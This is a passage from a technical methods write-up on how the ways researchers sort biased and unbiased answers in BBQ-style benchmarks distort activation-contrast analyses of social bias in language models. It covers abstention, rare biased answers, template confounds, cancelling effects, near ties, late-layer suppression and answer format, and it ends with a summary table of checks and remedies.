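One remedy is to compare biased answers only with answers that name the other person. Another, which keeps every item, is to leave the prompt unchanged and record which of the two people scores higher, even when "unknown" scores highest. Ignoring "unknown" in this way can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues tested whether steering changed the answers in each category, first counting "unknown" as an answer and then ignoring it. For age, the change was highly significant when "unknown" counted, but not when it was ignored (p = 0.10). For questions that cross race with gender, the change was significant only when "unknown" was ignored (p = 0.0008,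 compared with 0.14 when it counted).

### Biased answers are rare

Instruction tuning mainly makes models abstain, as Jeong and colleagues found, so a tuned model may give very few biased answers. The average activation over a handful of items is then mostly noise. Suppose the true difference between the two sets has length $d$, each of the $D$ entries of an activation varies independently with variance 1, and the sets contain $n_B$ and $n_N$ items. The cosine between the estimated contrast and the true difference is about

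$$\cos \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + D\left(\frac{1}{n_B} + \frac{1}{n_N}\right)}}.$$

Take 10 biased answers, a very large number of other answers, 4,096 entries and a true difference of length 5. The noise in the estimate has a length of about $\sqrt{4096/10} \approx 20.2$, four times that of the difference itself, and the cosine is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{25 + 409.6}} \approx 0.24.$$

The estimated direction is about 76 degrees away from the true one, yet it would seem to separate the two sets perfectly on the ten items used to compute it. Its length would be about 20.8, compared with 20.2 if there were no true difference, so checking the length would not reveal the error either.

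This direction could still pass a test on new items. The two sets would differ along it by 5 × 0.24 = 1.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.80. It would work less well for steering, because a push of length one would move the activation by 0.24 along the true difference and by 0.97 along noise. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 with the true difference would take about 55 biased answers, and reaching 0.9 would take about 700. Real activations don't vary equally in every entry, so these figures are only a guide.

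Counts this low do occur. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, asked each of ten models 928 ambiguous BBQ questions in each of five runs. Their average scores imply that Qwen2.5-72B gave about 27 biased answers per run and Llama-3.3-70B about 95.

To check an estimate, a researcher can split both sets in half at random, compute the contrast in each half, and take the cosine $r$ between the two results. Under the same assumptions, the full contrast has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the true difference. With ten biased answers, $r$ would be only about 0.03. A high $r$ shows that the estimate is stable, but a contrast that captures the topic of the questions would also be stable.

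Pooling biased answers from several categories reduces the noise. If the categories share one difference, using 100 answers instead of 10 raises the cosine from 0.24 to 0.62. But if ten categories had ten unrelated differences, each of length 5, the pooled contrast would have a cosine of about 0.08 with any one of them, which is lower than the 0.24 without pooling.

Matching can achieve as much with fewer answers. Suppose we pair each biased item with one from the same template that the model answered differently, and the noise in their activations has correlation $\rho$. The difference within a pair then has variance $2(1-\rho)$ per entry. With $\rho = 0.95$, ten pairs give the same cosine of 0.62 as 100 pooled answers. If $\rho$ is below 0.5, the pairs are noisier than a comparison with a large unmatched set.

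A researcher can also relate the activations to the gap between the two people's scores instead of counting answers. Every item has such a gap, so this is often the best method when a model almost always abstains.

### The two sets come from different topics

If biased answers come mainly from some templates and the other answers from others, the contrast partly captures topic. A table of answers by template is enough to reveal the risk. Let $\pi_B(t)$ and $\pi_N(t)$ be the shares of the biased and other answers that come from template $t$, and compute

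$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \big|\pi_B(t) - \pi_N(t)\big|.$$

$T$ is 0 if both sets have the same mix of templates and 1 if no template contributes to both. In the earlier example of appearance and gender identity, $T$ is about 0.33 when computed over topics instead of templates. At $T = 1$, no analysis of the sorted answers can separate the bias from the topic, however many items there are.

Matching also removes this problem. The researcher subtracts activations within each template, then averages the differences. This excludes templates that always get the same kind of answer, so it helps to write several versions of each template and find out where the model's answers vary.

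### Opposite effects cancel

An average can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. One way to test for this is to quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten instruction-tuned models with five quantized versions of each on 13 datasets. These included 29,238 ambiguous BBQ questions and an association test in which models pair social groups with positive and negative words.

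On both of these datasets, 13 to 14 per cent of answers changed even where the average bias score showed no significant change. The figure was 21 per cent on a set of multi-turn conversations, but there a second model judged whether each response was safe. When a human annotator checked this judge on other open-ended datasets, they confirmed only 64 per cent of the changes it had detected. The BBQ figure doesn't depend on a judge model, because the answers come from a fixed list.

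The study's evidence that stable averages hide harm to particular groups is weaker. Hua and colleagues describe effects that differ between groups by up to 33 percentage points within the same model, but that figure seems to combine results from two models. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in a compressed Qwen2.5-14B, while biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in a compressed Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the second model, biased answers about women also rose, by 17.0 points, so the rise wasn't specific to men.

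A comparison within Qwen2.5-14B supports the claim better. On average across its compressed versions, biased answers fell by 10.3 points on questions about short people and rose by 11.0 points on questions about Nigerians. However, these changes were among the most extreme for any group, and the groups had only 64 and 40 questions, respectively.

Activation differences can also cancel. If the difference between paired prompts is $v$ on half of the items and $-v$ on the other half, the average is zero although every pair differs. This can easily happen with BBQ, because its paired questions reverse which person is the stereotyped answer. To check for it, the researcher can compute the contrast separately for each group and each version of the question, and look for strongly negative cosines between the results. The researcher can then use the stereotype to fix the sign of each difference in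 advance, or report the groups separately.

### The answers are close to a tie

A small disturbance can tip a close decision, which explains many of the changes that Hua and colleagues found. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities over the options, scaled so that 0 is certainty and 1 is an even split. On BBQ, 6 per cent of low-uncertainty answers changed, compared with 12 per cent of medium-uncertainty and 21 per cent of high-uncertainty ones. On a dataset where the models chose "can't tell" with near certainty, fewer than 1 per cent of answers changed.

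They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to be more or less certain before compressing it. The less certain versions changed more of their answers, which is evidence that uncertainty causes the changes, although fine-tuning may have altered other things too.

An even split between two of three options has an entropy of $\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$, so the medium category, from 0.33 to 0.66, includes exact ties between the two people. Most BBQ answers had an entropy near this value because the models gave "unknown" almost no probability. Many of the changed answers probably replaced one person with the other, with little change in the models' probabilities.

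Near ties weaken a contrast between sets sorted by answer, because nearly tied items land in either set by chance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of each set belongs in the other, the expected contrast shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times its true length. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a difference of length 5 shrinks to 2. In the example with ten biased answers, the cosine then falls from 0.24 to about 0.10.

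Sampling makes this worse, since the same prompt can end up in either set. The researcher can look at the gaps between the options' scores, sample several answers to each question, or repeat the run with the options in another order. If many answers change, the contrast should use the scores instead of the answers, or leave out the questions where the options' scores are closest.

### A late layer removes the difference

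Answers alone can't show whether a late block has canceled a difference from the middle layers, because the answers then come out even, as they would in a model that never had the difference.

The researcher can first measure the gap along a fixed direction at each layer, relative to the size of the activations, because rescaling alone can make a difference look smaller, as may have happened in the mortgage study. The researcher can then run both prompts again and replace the late block's output along that direction with its average over the two prompts. If the block had been cancelling the difference, the gap between the prompts' scores should widen. In the earlier toy example, the difference of 2 from layer 20 would remain after the block at layer 30. A null result is less informative because other blocks may compensate.

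When suppression is likely, an input contrast is better for finding out whether a difference exists. The answers can still show whether that difference matters for the task.

### The answer format changes

An analysis may hold for one answer format and fail for another. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* applies the survey research principle that the answer format is part of the measuring instrument.

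Jin and colleagues tested how far multiple-choice results carry over to stories. They took BBQ's contexts and hid which person did what. In one example, a man and a woman have both left graduate school, and "one" mentioned plans to marry and adopt children, while "the other" mentioned a new job opportunity. Ten models continued such stories, and GPT-4 judged whether and how each finished story identified the two people.

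Each story came in two versions that mentioned the people in opposite orders. A pair counted as neutral if both stories left the matter open, or if the model matched "one" and "the other" to the order of mention both times. The bias score was the share of stereotyped outcomes minus the share that went against the stereotype.

In English, 55 to 69 per cent of pairs were neutral, and every model's bias score was positive, from 0.10 to 0.18. The Korean scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.25. Jin and colleagues then compared these results with the same models' answers to ambiguous BBQ questions, using linear mixed-effects regressions, which allow for repeated measurements.

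| Comparison | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias score and story bias score | 0.015 (p = 0.832) | −0.102 (p = 0.048) |
| BBQ accuracy and story neutrality | −0.019 (p = 0.703) | −0.056 (p = 0.033) |

None of the coefficients shows a positive relationship, and the two Korean ones are slightly negative. But ten models are too few to determine whether a relationship exists. The correlation between the ten average bias scores in English is about 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.6.

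Part of the mismatch probably comes from abstention. On the English questions, Claude 3 Haiku named someone 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4o only 2 per cent. Their BBQ scores were 0.29 and 0.02, but their story scores were almost the same, at 0.157 and 0.161. Dividing a model's BBQ score by its answer rate leaves the preference term, $2p - 1$. When one does this with the averages that Jin and colleagues report, the Korean result reverses:

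| Correlation with the story bias score, across ten models | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias score | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| Preference term only | 0.25 | 0.87 |

In Korean, the models whose guesses were most stereotyped also wrote the most stereotyped stories. The ordinary BBQ score did not show this because those models guessed less often. The English correlation is too weak to support the same conclusion. Some of the models come from the same developer, and GPT-4o's English preference is based on only about 19 answers per run. General ability may be a third factor, since Jin and colleagues found that the more capable models in a family tended to score lower on BBQ and higher on stories.

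All of this concerns differences between models. For an activation analysis, it would be more useful to know whether a single model writes stereotyped stories on the same templates where it prefers the stereotype. Researchers can test this on a small sample before relying on multiple-choice answers. If the two formats disagree, they should fit and test the direction in the format they want to study.

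The same caution applies to written reasoning. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer BBQ questions and explain their choices. Llama 3 70B then labelled each explanation as biased or unbiased. The correlation between biased explanations and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and category. For age, nationality and socio-economic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that biased answers don't always come with biased thoughts.

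A correlation below 0.6 is less surprising than it sounds, because two yes-or-no labels with different frequencies can't correlate perfectly. Suppose 30 per cent of answers and 10 per cent of explanations were biased, and every biased explanation came with a biased answer. The correlation would still be only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.51.$$

Of the study's 55 correlations, 45 were significant at the 5 per cent level. Most of the exceptions were in religion and sexual orientation, which had only 160 and 112 test questions.

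The labels also have problems. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including answers against the stereotype and "unknown" answers to disambiguated questions. Their prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation second, so most explanations were probably justifications written after the choice.

In another experiment, each model received an explanation before it answered. Unbiased explanations generally improved the answers and biased ones made them worse. But an unbiased explanation of an ambiguous question often mentions that information is missing, which reveals the correct option. Explanations are also outputs, so the study compares two kinds of output and can't show whether the activations that produced an answer were biased.

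### When the analysis should work

Sorting by answer should be informative when the model has no usable way to abstain, the prompts are matched, both kinds of answer are frequent, and the resulting direction passes a held-out test. Whether abstention is usable depends on the benchmark and the model. Li and colleagues found that steering had little effect on the answer rate on StereoSet, where the third option is an irrelevant sentence, or on BBQ with Llama-3.2-3B.

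A suitable design for the maths question would use many templates, with about twenty versions of each that vary details such as names and wording. Scoring only the answers "the girl" and "the boy" would remove abstention from the comparison. The researcher would keep the templates on which the model clearly chooses the girl in some versions and the boy in others, then take the difference in activations between those two sets within each template. The order in which the two people appear must be balanced in both sets, or the contrast may capture order. Such a design needs several hundred biased answers by the rarity calculation, unless matching removes much of the noise.

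*Inside the Unfair Judge* meets most of these conditions because the judge always gives a grade and every altered input has an unaltered partner. However, the study kept only the pairs in which the grade changed.

In the held-out test, which has to use new templates, the direction should predict preference better than it predicts commitment.

| Condition | Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
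| The model's use of "unknown" varies | The direction changes abstention on disambiguated questions too | Count "unknown" among the answers that are not biased | Compare only the two people, by answers or scores |
| Biased answers are rare | The two sets separate perfectly on the fitting data, but steering is erratic | Cosine between contrasts from two halves of the data | Match items, pool categories that share a difference, or use scores |
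| The sets come from different topics | The direction predicts answers across templates but not within them | Compare the mix of templates in the two sets | Subtract within templates |
| Opposite effects cancel | The average is near zero, but results vary widely between groups | Compute contrasts by group and question version | Fix signs in advance or report groups separately |
| Answers are close to a tie | Answers change when the run is repeated | Score gaps, repeated samples, reordered options | Use scores or leave out the closest items |
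| A late layer removes the difference | Even answers with a clear gap in the middle layers | Average the late block's output over both prompts | Use an input contrast |
| The answer format changes | The direction works on multiple choice but not on free text | Run a sample of templates in both formats | Fit and test in the format that matters |
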